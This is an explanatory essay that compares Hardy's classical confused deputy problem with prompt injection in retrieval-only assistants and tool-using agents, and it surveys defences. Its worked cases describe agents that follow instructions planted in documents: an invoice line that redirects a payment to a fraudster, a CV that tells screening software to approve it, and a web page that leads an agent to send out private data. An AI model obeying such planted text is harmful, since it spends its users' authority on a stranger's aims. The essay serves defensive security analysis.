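# The Confused Deputy Problem in Language-Model Systems: Retrieval and Tool Access Compared

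## How language-model systems read, retrieve and act

The confused deputy problem is a security failure in which a program with authority uses it for someone who lacks that authority. Authority here means permission to read, change or send something on a computer system. The program is the deputy, and the people or organisations it acts for are its principals. The name comes from Norm Hardy's account of a compiler on a 1970s timesharing system. Security researchers now apply it to products built on large language models, which are programs that generate text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Such a product may have permission to open a company's files or pay its bills, and it also processes a lot of text from outside the company. A supplier's invoice can contain a sentence phrased as an instruction, and the model may produce the output that the sentence describes.

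The amount of harm depends on what the product can do with that output. For example, an office assistant might serve Alice, an employee who manages supplier accounts. In version A, Alice types a question, and the assistant searches the company's files and writes an answer on her screen. Version B can also send mail from Alice's mailbox and approve payments. Both versions use the same files, some of which came from outside the company, such as invoices, quotations, and letters that a colleague saved to a shared folder.

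Version A is a retrieval-only system, which by design can only look up documents and return an answer to a person. Version B is a tool-enabled agent, in which the model's output can trigger actions. The Cyber Security Centre for the Isle of Man makes a similar distinction in its advice, *Artificial intelligence prompt injection*. It warns that teams using AI to query internal documents may receive corrupted responses, while organisations whose assistants can access email, calendars or business systems risk exposed data and unauthorised actions.

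### One sequence of tokens

A language model takes in and produces tokens, which are words or pieces of words converted into numbers. Developers first train the model on a huge body of text to continue whatever sequence it receives. For a chat product, they then train it further on text laid out as an exchange of messages. This second stage changes what the model tends to write, but the chat it receives is "still just a sequence of tokens", as Hugging Face's guide for programmers, *Chat templates*, puts it.

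Programmers represent a conversation as a list of messages, each labelled with its speaker. Before the model runs, software joins the list into a single sequence and inserts control tokens, which are reserved markers that show where each message begins and whose it is. The markers are a convention that each model learns in training. Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B were trained from the same base model but use different markers, and Hugging Face warns that using the wrong ones makes such models perform drastically worse. If a programmer leaves out the marker that opens the model's reply, the model may continue writing the user's message.

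OpenAI (2025) documents a full prompt of this kind in its guide to Harmony, the format on which it trained its gpt-oss models. Harmony has five roles: system, developer, user, assistant (the model's own output) and tool (whatever a tool returned). In the guide's worked example, a single string contains the developer's instructions, a user's question about the weather, the model's request for a forecast and the forecast itself. Tool descriptions are also text in the prompt. According to OpenAI's *Function calling*, a guide to the company's commercial models, the software inserts tool definitions into the system message, where they count toward the model's input limit and customers pay for them as input.

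When Alice asks about an overdue invoice, the model receives the developer's instructions, her question and the text of the invoice in one sequence. The labels matter when instructions conflict, because Harmony ranks the roles, with system messages at the top and tool output at the bottom. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a similar scheme, the Chain of Command, which gives every instruction an "authority level". That phrase refers to rank among competing instructions, not to the power to open a file.

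A ranking that the model has learned is weaker than a rule that software enforces. The Harmony guide similarly says that specifying an output format in the prompt influences what the model writes but does not guarantee it, and that a developer who needs a guarantee has to add separate software that restricts which tokens the model can produce. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, states that current models do not enforce a security boundary between instructions and data within a prompt. Researchers disagree about whether anyone can fix this.

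### Retrieval

The model was not trained on Alice's company files. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) lets it use them by finding relevant passages when a question arrives and adding them to the prompt. OpenAI's *Retrieval*, the guide to one commercial service, shows the usual steps.

Before anyone asks a question, software splits each file into chunks, by default 800 tokens long with a 400-token overlap between consecutive chunks. An embedding model then turns each chunk into a long list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. The software stores these lists in an index.

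When Alice types her question, the software converts it into numbers in the same way and looks for the closest chunks. A common measure of closeness is cosine similarity. For a question *q* and a chunk *d*, it is

cos(*q*, *d*) = (*q* · *d*) / (|*q*| |*d*|),

which approaches 1 as the two lists point in the same direction. OpenAI illustrates the benefit with a question about when people went to the moon. A sentence dating the first lunar landing to July 1969 has no words in common with the question, yet its similarity score is 65%. A sentence about eating a moon cake shares more words with the question than any other candidate and scores 28%.

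Unless the developer asks for more, the service returns at most ten chunks, each with its score and the name of the file it came from. The application pastes the chunks into the prompt next to Alice's question, and the model writes an answer from both. *ConfusedPilot* (RoyChowdhury, Luo and colleagues, 2024) describes the same sequence in Copilot for Microsoft 365, an office assistant, which also runs a compliance check on the answer before the user sees it.

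The similarity score measures how well a passage fits a question, regardless of who wrote it, so a stranger's invoice is ranked in the same way as a memo from the finance director. A developer can narrow the search by attributes attached to each file, such as a date or a region, and could in principle use one to exclude outside material. That would not help Alice, because the invoices she is asking about come from outside. The index is also a separate copy of the material and can lag behind the original. OpenAI notes that search results may briefly include content from a file that has already been removed.

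### The tool loop

A model can only produce text. To let it do more, a developer describes tools to it, giving each tool's name, its use and the values it needs. Anthropic's *How tool use works* says that the model "never runs anything on its own". The model produces a structured request, and ordinary software carries it out and adds the result to the conversation.

Suppose Alice tells version B to pay a supplier's latest invoice if it matches the purchase order. The application sends the model her request and the tool definitions. The model outputs a call to the search tool with the supplier's name. The application runs the search and adds the invoice and the order to the prompt. The model runs again and outputs a call to the payment tool with an amount and an account number. The application makes the payment and adds the confirmation to the prompt, and the model tells Alice that the bill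 is paid. In the basic loop, which Anthropic and OpenAI describe in almost the same terms, the application executes each call and runs the model again until the output contains no call. A developer can add a check before the application executes a call, but the loop doesn't require one.

Some tools run on the model provider's own servers. Anthropic runs web search and page fetching this way, and the model may make several searches before the developer's application receives anything. The developer therefore cannot inspect a fetched page before the model reads it.

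Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, write one step of the loop as a formula:

*a*ₜ ~ *f*( · | *p*, *Tr*ₜ₋₁, *M*ₜ)

Here *a*ₜ is the agent's next action, which may be a tool call or a message to the user, and *f* is the model. The tilde means that the action is drawn from a probability distribution, which depends on the terms to the right of the bar: the user's prompt *p*, the trajectory *Tr* of earlier actions and their results, and the memory *M* that the agent keeps between sessions. Alice's instruction enters as *p*, and the supplier's invoice enters through *Tr* as a search result. Both influence the next action, and nothing in the expression ensures that only *p* can set the amount of a payment. If the application saves part of the invoice to memory, that text can influence later tasks as well.

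The values in a tool call matter as much as the choice of tool, because a correctly formed payment call can still send money to the wrong account. OpenAI advises developers not to have the model fill in values that the application already has. If a customer has picked an order from a menu, the application's code, not the model, should pass the order number to the refund function. OpenAI presents this as a way to make calls more reliable, but it also improves security because text in the prompt cannot change a value that the model never supplies.

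### Authentication, authorisation and credentials

Authentication establishes who is making a request, and authorisation determines what that party may do. Alice authenticates herself when she logs in with her password. If the file server then blocks her from opening the salary folder, it is applying an authorisation rule.

Siu and colleagues' model of an agent separates input sources from access permissions. At any moment, some sources are authenticated, such as a logged-in user, and others are not, such as a web page or an external file. A permission graph records who may reach which resources. For example, it links user A to user A's calendar but not to user B's. The agent has its own links in the graph so that it can reach resources on behalf of its users.

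The assistant needs credentials to use the file server or the payment system, and these can come from more than one place. With delegated credentials, the assistant acts as Alice, and the server applies her permissions. With a service account, the assistant has its own identity. That account usually needs access to everything that any of its users might need, so the assistant has to work out which files Alice may see. A product can also combine the two, as version B of Alice's assistant does. Both versions search through a service account that can read all the shared files, and they are supposed to return only those that Alice may open. Version B sends mail and approves payments with credentials that Alice has delegated to it.

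These permissions grow because broader access is convenient. An assistant must be able to read data to retrieve it, as RoyChowdhury and colleagues point out, and it needs write permission once a company wants it to automate work on the company's documents. Siu and colleagues assume that some of an agent's tools can reach only a single user's data, while others work across the whole system.

None of these credentials identifies who wrote a given sentence in the prompt. Alice's login proves only that she opened the session. When the payment tool receives a call, it can check that the credentials are valid and that the amount is within her limit, but both checks will pass whether the account number came from Alice or from someone else's document.

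### Direct and indirect prompt injection

Prompt injection is the insertion of text into a model's input so that the model follows it instead of its intended instructions. Willison (2022) proposed the term in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* on 12 September 2022, a day after Riley Goodside published examples in which text submitted for translation overrode the instruction to translate it. The name is an analogy with SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. In both cases, programmers had joined their own text and a stranger's into one string. Goodside's examples show direct prompt injection, in which the person using the system tries to override the developer's instructions through the application's input.

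Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, introduced the term indirect prompt injection for attacks in which the user is innocent. The attacker puts instructions into content that a model will read while working for someone else, and does not need to use the product. The instructions might be on a web page found by a search, in an email processed by an assistant or in a file in a document collection. Greshake and colleagues showed that such attacks worked against Microsoft's Bing Chat and against test applications they had built on GPT-4. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV instructing the recruiter's screening software to approve it.

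An instruction inside a document can be legitimate. Alice may save a list of chores to a file and tell the assistant to work through it. Siu and colleagues object to definitions that depend only on whether data contains a prompt, and they observe that a request to delete a file can be worded identically in a routine clean-up and in an act of sabotage. They say indirect injection occurs when the agent follows instructions from an unauthorised source and the resulting action does not serve the user's task. In a direct injection, by their account, an authorised user gives a prompt that conflicts with higher-privilege instructions, such as the developer's.

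Indirect injection is the closer match to the confused deputy, because the assistant uses Alice's authority to follow someone else's instruction. Direct injection can also fit. If Alice persuades the assistant to show her the salary folder, which its service account can read but she cannot, she is borrowing the service account's authority.

### "Retrieval-only" as a design intention

The label on version A describes what its designers meant it to do, but a real product may do more. Retrieval now often runs through the tool loop. In OpenAI's *File search*, the developer adds a search tool to the model's list of tools, and the system runs a search when the model's output calls for one. A version A built this way already has all the machinery of version B, with a single read-only tool. Adding one more tool to the list can be enough to turn it into an agent.

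The search may also extend beyond the company. According to RoyChowdhury and colleagues, Copilot for Microsoft 365 can check facts on the open internet if it has access, and a request to an outside website sends information to whoever runs that site. The answer can also carry data out, since it may contain a link or an image that Alice's browser will fetch from an outside server. An outbound channel is any route by which data in the model's input can reach an outsider. Version A has none as described, but the installed product may have one, depending on details such as how the chat window displays images.

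## The confused deputy in classical computer security

### The compiler at Tymshare

In the 1970s, a company called Tymshare sold computing time on shared machines and offered its customers a compiler. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes how a customer used this compiler to destroy the company's billing records, about eleven years before the article appeared. Hardy calls the account a "nearly true story" because it changes some inessential details.

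The compiler was in a system directory called SYSX. Customers who ran it could name a file to receive optional debugging output. Tymshare's programmers also made the compiler record statistics about which language features people used in a file called STAT, also in SYSX. The compiler's code included the name STAT, so customers never had to supply it.

The compiler needed to write files in SYSX, which ordinary customers could not do. Tymshare therefore gave it a "home files license", which allowed a program to write files in its own directory.

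SYSX also contained BILL, the billing file. A customer found out its name and gave it to the compiler as the file for debugging output. Three things then happened:

1. The compiler passed the name to the operating system and asked to open that file for writing.
2. The operating system checked the compiler's rights. The file was in SYSX and the compiler had its license, so the request passed.
3. The compiler wrote debugging output over the billing records, and Tymshare lost them.

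No part of the system malfunctioned. The compiler wrote its output where the customer had asked, and the operating system applied its rule correctly. But under that rule, the system checked only whether the compiler had permission to write to BILL, and no step checked whether the customer did.

Frantz (2015) gives a second account in *Do capabilities work?*, a message to a cryptography mailing list. It connects the license with the SDS 940, one of the machines that Tymshare ran. Frantz explains that the designers of such early systems assumed people were running code they had written themselves and could therefore trust. The compiler didn't fit this assumption, because the customer was running someone else's program, which had rights of its own.

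### The repairs that Hardy considered

Hardy considers three ways the compiler could check file names and finds a problem with each. Refusing any file outside the customer's directory would block customers who have good reasons to send output elsewhere. Refusing any file in SYSX would block people who had a legitimate right to put files there, and the directory did not exist under that name when programmers wrote the output code. Refusing BILL by name would not protect the other sensitive files in SYSX, so someone would have to revise the compiler whenever a new one appeared.

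In each version, the compiler has to infer from a name what the customer is allowed to do. Alan Karp, who researches the safety of AI agents, still meets people who think better input checking would solve the problem. In *Gemini discusses Confused Deputy* (2026), a mailing-list thread that Mark Miller started, Karp says these people wrongly assume that the deputy has a bug. He adds that telling a deputy each requester's permissions can itself violate a policy or a law, such as HIPAA, the American health-privacy law.

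Hardy also denies that the output code had a bug. The code was correct when it was written and became wrong when Tymshare gave the compiler its license. To notice this, someone would have had to examine every place where the compiler wrote a file, and even then the right change would not have been clear. The operating system's rules were just as hard to adjust, because each clause that let programs open more files created security problems in programs that had been secure, and each restriction broke working programs. The last time Hardy wrote down the conditions for opening a file, they contained fourteen "ands" and "ors".

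Narrowing the license would have helped only partly. If it had covered only STAT, the billing records would have survived, but a customer could still have named STAT and destroyed the statistics. Hardy reminds readers devising their own solutions that STAT needs protection too. Karp goes further and says that the principle of least privilege, which gives each program only the rights it needs, has nothing to do with the confused deputy. That seems too strong as practical advice, since a narrower license would have limited the loss, but Karp is right about the cause, because the compiler needed to write to STAT.

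As a repair, Tymshare added a system call (a request from a program to the operating system) that let the compiler "switch hats" by choosing, before it opened a file, whether to use its own license or the customer's authority. A request to open BILL with the customer's authority would then fail, as it should. But some applications soon needed more than two authorities, and authority also covered things other than files. Hardy found no obvious way to generalise the call, and it required changes across the system.

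These failures led Hardy to conclude that the compiler had authority from two sources, Tymshare's license and the customer who ran it. It used the license for statistics and was supposed to use the customer's authority for debugging output, but it could not indicate to the operating system which authority it was using. Hardy also points out that one mechanism specified which file to write and a separate one authorised the writing. The customer designated BILL as the output file, but the permission to write to it came from Tymshare. Karp's definition describes this situation: "A confused deputy uses its permissions on a resource designated by someone else."

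### Access lists and capabilities

Computer scientists often show permissions in an access matrix, a table that Butler Lampson described in 1971. It has a row for each subject, meaning a user or program that can act, and a column for each resource. For Tymshare, a small one would look like this:

| | Customer's debug file | STAT | BILL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | write | none | none |
| Compiler's license | none | write | write |

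When the customer runs the compiler, the running program has the rights in both rows. A request to write to BILL succeeds because one of the rows allows it.

A system can store this table by column or by row. Storing it by column gives each resource an access control list (ACL), which records who may use it. BILL's list would include the compiler's right to write to BILL. Storing it by row gives each subject a list of its own rights, called capabilities. Because the two arrangements contain the same entries, many people concluded that they are equivalent.

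Miller, Yee and Shapiro argue in *Capability Myths Demolished* (2003) that access lists and capabilities are not equivalent. An access matrix shows who has which rights at one moment, but it leaves out how those rights change and how a program refers to the resource it wants. With access lists, a program refers to a file by a name that is separate from the permissions, so a user can name the file "BILL" without having permission to use it. In a capability system, each entry in a program's list points to a resource, and the program uses that entry to refer to it.

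A capability is a reference that both identifies a resource and grants the right to use it, and programs cannot forge one. Frantz's second 2015 message, headed *Capability Myths Demolished*, gives simple rules for the version known as object capabilities. A program can get a capability only by starting with it, receiving it from another program, or creating the thing it refers to. The program can then only use the capability or pass it on.

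Under these rules, Tymshare would have installed the compiler with a capability for STAT. A customer who wanted debugging output would have supplied a capability for the output file, but could not have supplied one for BILL because the customer had none. The compiler would not have needed to inspect file names or choose which authority to use, because each capability would have carried exactly the authority needed for its file.

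Unix file descriptors are close to capabilities. A file descriptor is a number that a program uses to refer to an open file, and the program cannot gain access to another file by guessing a number. Lecture slides from the University of Texas, also called *The Confused Deputy*, use descriptors to fix the compiler. A small launcher program with limited authority opens the debug file and passes the descriptor to the compiler. If the customer names BILL as the debug file, the launcher cannot open it, so the compiler never receives a descriptor for it. Miller and colleagues call descriptors nearly equivalent to object capabilities. The main difference is that an access list controls the channel through which one program passes a descriptor to another.

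Hardy had expected capabilities to take up most of a system's storage. Hardy reports that they instead replaced so many other mechanisms that capability systems were usually smaller than comparable systems with access lists, and that their performance was excellent. Hardy worked for Key Logic, the company behind the KeyKOS capability system, and gives no measurements in the article.

### Designation and ambient authority

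Miller and colleagues compare several models of access by seven properties, two of which matter most for confused deputies. A system has "no designation without authority" if referring to a resource always conveys the right to use it, and "no ambient authority" if a program must select the authority it uses each time it acts.

Ambient authority is authority a program exercises without selecting it. Miller and colleagues compare it to a world of doors without keys, where each door opens by itself for anyone who is allowed through. With Unix file permissions, for example, a program asks to open a file without presenting a particular credential, and the system grants or denies the request based on all the rights the program has.

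Keys would be an improvement because the compiler could keep one for its own records and accept another from the customer for debugging output. As long as it used each key for its intended purpose, it could not be a confused deputy. But keys are still separate from doors, so the customer could name a door without handing over a key. If the compiler then tried every key on its ring until one worked, it could again become a confused deputy.

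Object capabilities avoid this by combining the key and the directions to the door. They have both properties, because a program that can refer to a resource only through a capability selects its authority whenever it refers to something. Miller and colleagues rate the three models as follows:

| Model | No designation without authority | No ambient authority | Confused deputies |
|---|---|---|---|
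| Access lists | no | no | danger |
| Capabilities as keys | no | yes | better |
| Object capabilities | yes | yes | best |

They do not promise that a program with capabilities will always behave well. They write that "no security model can prevent people from writing bad programs". They make a firm claim about one common attack, in which someone designates a resource they are not supposed to reach.

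Close makes a stronger case against access lists in *ACLs Don't* (2009), arguing that they cannot produce correct decisions when more than two principals are involved, because the system loses necessary information as messages pass from one to the next. At Tymshare, the operating system received the request from the compiler, with no record that the customer had chosen the file.

One response is to keep that record. MITRE's *CWE-441*, the entry for confused deputies in a widely used catalogue of software weaknesses, advises that an intermediary should forward the identity of whoever started a request. This works when the deputy acts only for the requester. At Tymshare, attaching the customer's identity to every request would have protected BILL, but it would also have prevented the compiler from writing to STAT. The compiler would still have needed a way to mark which requests were its own,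 which was the purpose of switching hats.

Frantz quotes criticism from Jerry Leichter, who thought the paper by Miller and colleagues made excellent points but called it a polemic. Leichter objected that it defends capabilities with new extensions without allowing access lists the same chance to improve, and that it picks examples that suit capabilities. His counterexample was VMS, an operating system that could add a program's own access list to the others while that program ran. Frantz replied that the paper uses no extensions, since systems with object capabilities date from the 1970s. Leichter may be right about the choice of examples, but the VMS feature would not have saved the billing file, because extra rights that apply while a particular program runs are much like the home files license.

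### A formal definition

People argued about confused deputies for almost thirty years without a precise test for whether a program was one. Rajani, Garg and Rezk offer what they believe is the first formal definition in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* (2016). They use a small programming language with conditionals, loops and assignments to memory locations. Each location *r* has an owner, *O*(*r*), and they rank principals by authority. Code may write to *r* only if the principal it runs for ranks at least as high as the owner.

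The program under test has a gap where the adversary can insert any code, which runs with the adversary's own low authority. In a slightly simplified notation, let *E*[*c*](*r*) be the final value in *r* when the adversary inserts code *c*. Let *A*[*c*](*r*) be the final value when the adversary's code runs alone, from the same starting memory. The program is free from confused deputy attacks if, for every *c* and every location *r* that the adversary wants to change, at least one of these conditions holds:

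- No adversary control: *E*[*c*](*r*) = *E*[*c′*](*r*) for every other piece of code *c′*.
- Direct adversary write: *E*[*c*](*r*) = *A*[*c″*](*r*) for some piece of code *c″*.

A confused deputy attack exists when an adversary can affect a value through a program but could not have produced the result alone. An adversary who could have written the value directly would not need a deputy.

Hardy's compiler fails both conditions of this test. Suppose the customer gives the compiler a source program and a reference to BILL as the place for the output. Changing the source program changes the compiled code that ends up in BILL, so the customer controls what is written there. The customer could not have written that code to BILL directly. Access-list rules allow the attack because they check only whether the compiler may write to BILL.

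Rajani and colleagues' version of capabilities adds an earlier check. Whenever code computes a write reference, the system tests whether the running principal may use it. The customer's code therefore never gets a reference to BILL to pass on. Any reference it can pass is to a location it could already write to, which satisfies the condition for a direct write. Checking every value would add substantial overhead in a real system, and Rajani and colleagues present this as an ideal model of how capabilities work.

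### Influence without a reference

Rajani and colleagues call the compiler case explicit designation, because the adversary passes the deputy a reference to the target. They also describe implicit designation, in which the deputy already has the reference and the adversary influences what the deputy writes to the target.

For example, suppose a program copies a number from a request form into a ledger. Customers can write on the form but not in the ledger, and the program hard-codes both locations. Any number the adversary writes on the form ends up in the ledger. The adversary therefore controls the ledger's contents without being able to write to it directly, so the program fails the test.

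Capabilities do not prevent this attack, because the program legitimately holds its reference to the ledger and the adversary supplied only a number. Rajani and colleagues suggest that SQL injection could be a real example of this, with the web server as the deputy.

The adversary's influence can be even less direct. In another of their examples, the deputy's code contains both 41 and 42, and the adversary decides which one it writes by setting a true-or-false value, without supplying the location or the number.

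Rajani and colleagues prove that capabilities stop every confused deputy attack under certain restrictions. Neither the deputy's code nor the starting memory may contain a reference to a location that the adversary wants to change but cannot write to directly. But a deputy normally exists to do something that its users cannot. They acknowledge that the restrictions make the language useless for almost all practical purposes.

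This result refutes the broad belief that capabilities rule out confused deputies, but not the narrower claim by Miller and colleagues that capabilities prevent attacks in which the adversary designates a forbidden resource. The broad belief is easy to hold under Karp's definition of "confused deputy", since a customer who writes 42 on a form has not designated the ledger.

The broader meaning of "confused deputy" covers too much to give much guidance about what to repair. MITRE notes that it could describe most vulnerabilities that need an active attacker, including SQL injection and buffer overflows, because the vulnerable program already has the authority that the attacker misuses. Rajani and colleagues' distinction is more useful in practice because it separates attacks that capabilities can stop from those that need another defence. It applies equally when the deputy is a language model.

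### Tracking where values come from

Rajani and colleagues propose provenance tracking as the defence for implicit designation. It records the source of each value so that rules can depend on that source. Later designers have applied the idea to language-model agents, for example in the CaMeL system.

In this model, every value is labeled with a principal who ranks no higher than any principal whose data went into it. A value computed from the compiler's data and the customer's data therefore gets the customer's low label. Before the program writes to a location, the system compares the value's label with the location's owner and stops the write if the label ranks too low. In the ledger example, the number 42 comes from the form, so it has the customer's label. The ledger's owner ranks higher than the customer, so the write fails.

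This simple version, which the authors call explicit-only tracking, misses the example with the true-or-false value. There, 41 and 42 are constants in the deputy's own code and have the highest label. Full provenance tracking solves this by also labelling the current point in the program. When the program enters a branch because of a value from the adversary, that label drops, and it returns to its earlier level when the branch ends. The program can write to a location *r* only if

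ℓ(reference) ⊓ ℓ(value) ⊓ *pc* ≥ *O*(*r*).

Here ℓ is a label, *pc* is the label of the current point in the program, and ⊓ gives the highest principal that ranks no higher than any of the labels it combines. A low label on any of the three stops a write to a location with a high-ranking owner.

The table shows what happens to the three attacks under each set of rules:

| Attack | Access lists | Capabilities | Explicit-only tracking | Full tracking |
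|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer passes a reference to BILL | succeeds | stopped | stopped | stopped |
| Program copies the customer's number into the ledger | succeeds | succeeds | stopped | stopped |
| Customer's true-or-false value selects the number | succeeds | succeeds | succeeds | stopped |

Full tracking prevents every confused deputy attack that can be expressed in the paper's language, with no restrictions on the program or its starting memory. It works by enforcing a stricter property, information-flow integrity. The standard form of this property, called non-interference, requires that low-ranking data have no effect on high-ranking locations. If two runs start with memories that differ only in locations the adversary can write to, all other locations must match when the runs finish, whatever code the adversary inserted in either run.

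Every program that satisfies non-interference is free from confused deputy attacks, but the reverse is not true. For example, a program that copies the form into the ledger and never lets the adversary run code violates non-interference, because a different number on the form at the start would produce a different ledger. But the definition of a confused deputy attack keeps the starting memory fixed and varies only the adversary's code. Since this program runs no such code, it is free from confused deputy attacks.

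Full tracking and explicit-only tracking would both stop that harmless program. Full tracking also takes more work at runtime, and explicit-only tracking is expected to be far more efficient. A designer who chooses explicit-only tracking accepts that an adversary may still influence which branch a program takes.

Some influence is also necessary. In Rajani and colleagues' version of the compiler story, the compiler charges customers according to their source code, so the bill has to depend on something the customer wrote. A programmer can mark such a step as endorsed, which means that the deputy is acting on the customer's data on purpose. The system then skips the label check, and the definition of an attack no longer covers that step, so the proof does not rule out customers exploiting a flaw in the billing calculation. Provenance tracking thus reduces the number of places a programmer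 has to examine, but someone still has to decide which influences are acceptable.

The proofs also concern only writing. The model lets code read any location for which it has a read reference, so the definition does not cover a deputy that an adversary tricks into revealing a secret.

### Cross-site request forgery

Web browsers made the confused deputy an everyday problem. When someone logs in to a bank's website, the bank gives the browser a cookie, a small piece of data that the browser sends back with later requests to identify the user. In the example in MDN's *Cross-site request forgery (CSRF)*, the logged-in user visits a malicious page that makes the browser send the bank a request to transfer money. If the browser attaches the cookie, the bank's server accepts the request as the user's. The browser is then in the same position as Hardy's compiler, because the attacker's page designates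 the payment and the user's cookie authorises it. Valsorda, in *Cross-Site Request Forgery* (2025), defines the attack as a confused deputy attack that uses the cookie's ambient authority. The classic defence is for the bank to put an unpredictable token in its own pages and reject any request without it. Valsorda recommends a newer method, a simple form of provenance tracking in which the browser adds a header that tells the server whether a request came from another site. All major browsers have supported this header since 2023. Browser makers also tried to withhold cookies from many cross-site requests by default, but Valsorda reports that this mostly failed because it broke too many websites, especially those that let people log in through another service. Cross-site request forgery rose from fourth to third in MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses*, although none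 of the vulnerabilities behind that ranking were in the catalogue of those that attackers are known to have exploited.

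## How far the pattern fits a language model

Version B of Alice's assistant, which can pay bills and send mail, resembles Hardy's compiler quite closely. Suppose a supplier's invoice contains a line directing payment to a fraudster's bank account, and the assistant pays the bill into it. The parts correspond as follows:

| Part | Tymshare | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Deputy | the compiler | the assistant |
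| Principals | Tymshare and the customer | Alice and her employer |
| Authority | the home files license | Alice's delegated right to approve payments |
| Designation | the customer names BILL | the invoice gives an account number |
| Confusion | the license covers a file that the customer chose | Alice's right covers an account that the fraudster chose |

The match is weakest in the row for principals. Tymshare's customer was allowed to give the compiler instructions but named a file that should have been off limits, whereas the fraudster isn't allowed to give the assistant any instructions.

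It is also unclear which component is the deputy. David C, writing for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), calls the language model the deputy. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) treats the model as an untrusted parser and calls the runtime, the ordinary software that executes the model's tool calls, the deputy. On this account, the runtime becomes a confused deputy when it checks only that a tool exists and that the values are in the right format. The choice affects what people think they can repair, because programmers know how to add a check to a runtime, but nobody can yet guarantee that a model will follow only the right people's instructions.

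### A user who lacks the right

Researchers use "confused deputy" in two senses. In the narrow sense, the user asks for something that the agent may do and the user may not. Siu and colleagues define this with their permission graph. If *R* is the set of permitted links between parties and resources, a confused deputy attack occurs when an action reaches a target for which

(user, target) ∉ *R* but (agent, target) ∈ *R*.

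Their example resembles Alice's request for the salary folder. A logged-in employee asks an agent to show all salaries from a personnel database that the agent is allowed to query but the employee is not. This is close to the original story, in which the customer who gave the order also lacked permission for what it involved.

Siu and colleagues classify the attack under source authorisation, their requirement that an agent follow instructions only from authorised sources, but it doesn't quite fit there. Their test for this requirement is whether the source is authenticated, and the employee is. The request does violate a different requirement, data isolation, which forbids information from flowing between parties that the graph does not link. The employee's words flow into a query to a database that the employee may not use.

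### A document's author who borrows the user's rights

In the wide sense, the user may have every right that the agent exercises, and the person who lacks those rights wrote something the agent reads. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) puts this most briefly: "The agent is authorized; the use is not intended." David C describes an attacker who coerces a privileged component into making a request on the attacker's behalf. *Silent Egress* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) applies the term to an agent that previews a web page and then sends private data to the page's author.

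Lan and colleagues write that in the classical problem the ambiguity was about which principal the deputy served, whereas an agent is unsure what its principal intended. This is only partly right. When a web page contains an instruction to send data somewhere, the problem is still that the page's author and the user are different people, which a reliable record of who wrote what would reveal. But if the user has asked the agent to act on the page, the difficulty is the user's intention, because the record would show only that the instruction came from a source the user chose.

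Siu and colleagues put these attacks in a separate class, indirect prompt injection, for which they require two failures at once:

*s* ∉ *S*_auth for some source *s* of the instruction, and *H*ₐ = 0.

Here *S*_auth is the set of authenticated sources, and *H*ₐ is a judgment of whether the action serves the user's task (1 if it does, 0 if not). This second requirement is called action alignment. Following a recipe's instruction to bake at 350°F is not an attack, even if the recipe comes from an unauthenticated website, because baking serves the user's aim of making dinner. Forwarding customer data because of an instruction in an email fails both tests if the user wanted only a summary.

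The permission-graph condition cannot detect this kind of attack. Alice is allowed to approve payments, so no link between her and the payment system is missing when a payment goes to the fraudster.

However, the definition has its own gap, which one of Siu and colleagues' examples shows. A user asks a cooking assistant to order ingredients, and the recipe contains an instruction to use a particular payment card. They call this a violation even though the purchase serves the user's task, because only the user should choose the card. Yet their formal definition of a secure action allows an unauthenticated source whenever the action serves the task, and their definition of injection covers only actions that don't. Both definitions therefore permit the purchase. Alice's invoice raises the same problem. She asked for the supplier to be paid, so a judge that sees only the task and the proposed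 payment may well return 1. To return 0, it would need information about which account belongs to the supplier.

### Checking the user and checking the text

Each sense of the term requires a different check. For the salary request, the system should check the employee's permissions, which it can do by running the query with the employee's credentials instead of the agent's. This wouldn't stop the invoice fraud, because the fraudster is exploiting Alice's own credentials. For the invoice, the system has to find out who supplied the account number and whether that person is allowed to choose where the money goes.

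In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Surapani, Dolabehera Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) propose for this reason that the system keep two graphs and consult both whenever the agent calls a tool. A delegation graph records who passed authority to whom, and a provenance graph records where content came from and where it may go. Alice's inbox appears in both because the assistant needs permission to read it and the messages inside can steer the assistant.

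David C recommends a simpler rule that came out of an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes information from a party, its privileges drop to that party's. An assistant that has read a stranger's email could do only what the company would let the stranger do. The rule covers the wide sense without requiring any judgment about what the text means, but it also blocks useful actions, since version B could no longer pay the invoice after reading it.

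### The NCSC's case that models are "inherently confusable"

David C's main argument is that prompt injection differs from its namesake, SQL injection, in a way that matters for defence. Programmers prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries. The program sends the database a command with a gap in it, and the database parses the command before the user's text fills the gap. The database then treats whatever the user typed as a value. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that this works because SQL has a grammar, which lets a parser tell commands from data.

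*StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) gives an older example of the same kind of repair. Early telephone networks carried control signals on the same channel as callers' voices, so people could get free calls by playing a 2600 Hz tone into the handset. Telephone companies eventually stopped this by moving the control signals to a separate channel.

According to David C, a language model makes no distinction between instructions and data. A database engine executes instructions and stores data as separate operations, whereas a model processes all its input the same way, by predicting the next token. David C therefore suggests treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". Developers can fix a classical confused deputy, but with a model they can only make attacks less likely and less harmful. They should assume that an attacker may be able to use any tool the model can call, and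 limit those tools in ordinary software. If a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk, it may be a poor use for a language model.

David C writes at one point in the article that prompt injection "may never be totally mitigated" in the way that SQL injection can be, and argues at another that the risk cannot be mitigated. The argument better supports the more cautious wording, because it describes how current models work and does not show that every possible model must work that way.

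David C lists three lines of research that try to add the missing distinction: detecting attacks, training models to prioritize real instructions, and marking which text is data. Detection is the least promising if it relies on known phrases, because an attacker can keep rewording an instruction.

### Training a model to rank instructions

Telling a model which instructions take priority helps very little. *IHEval* (2025) tested models with and without a paragraph stating that system messages outrank user messages, which outrank tool outputs, and found no noticeable improvement from including it. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024) found that training a model on examples of a similar ranking worked far better than giving it the ranking in writing.

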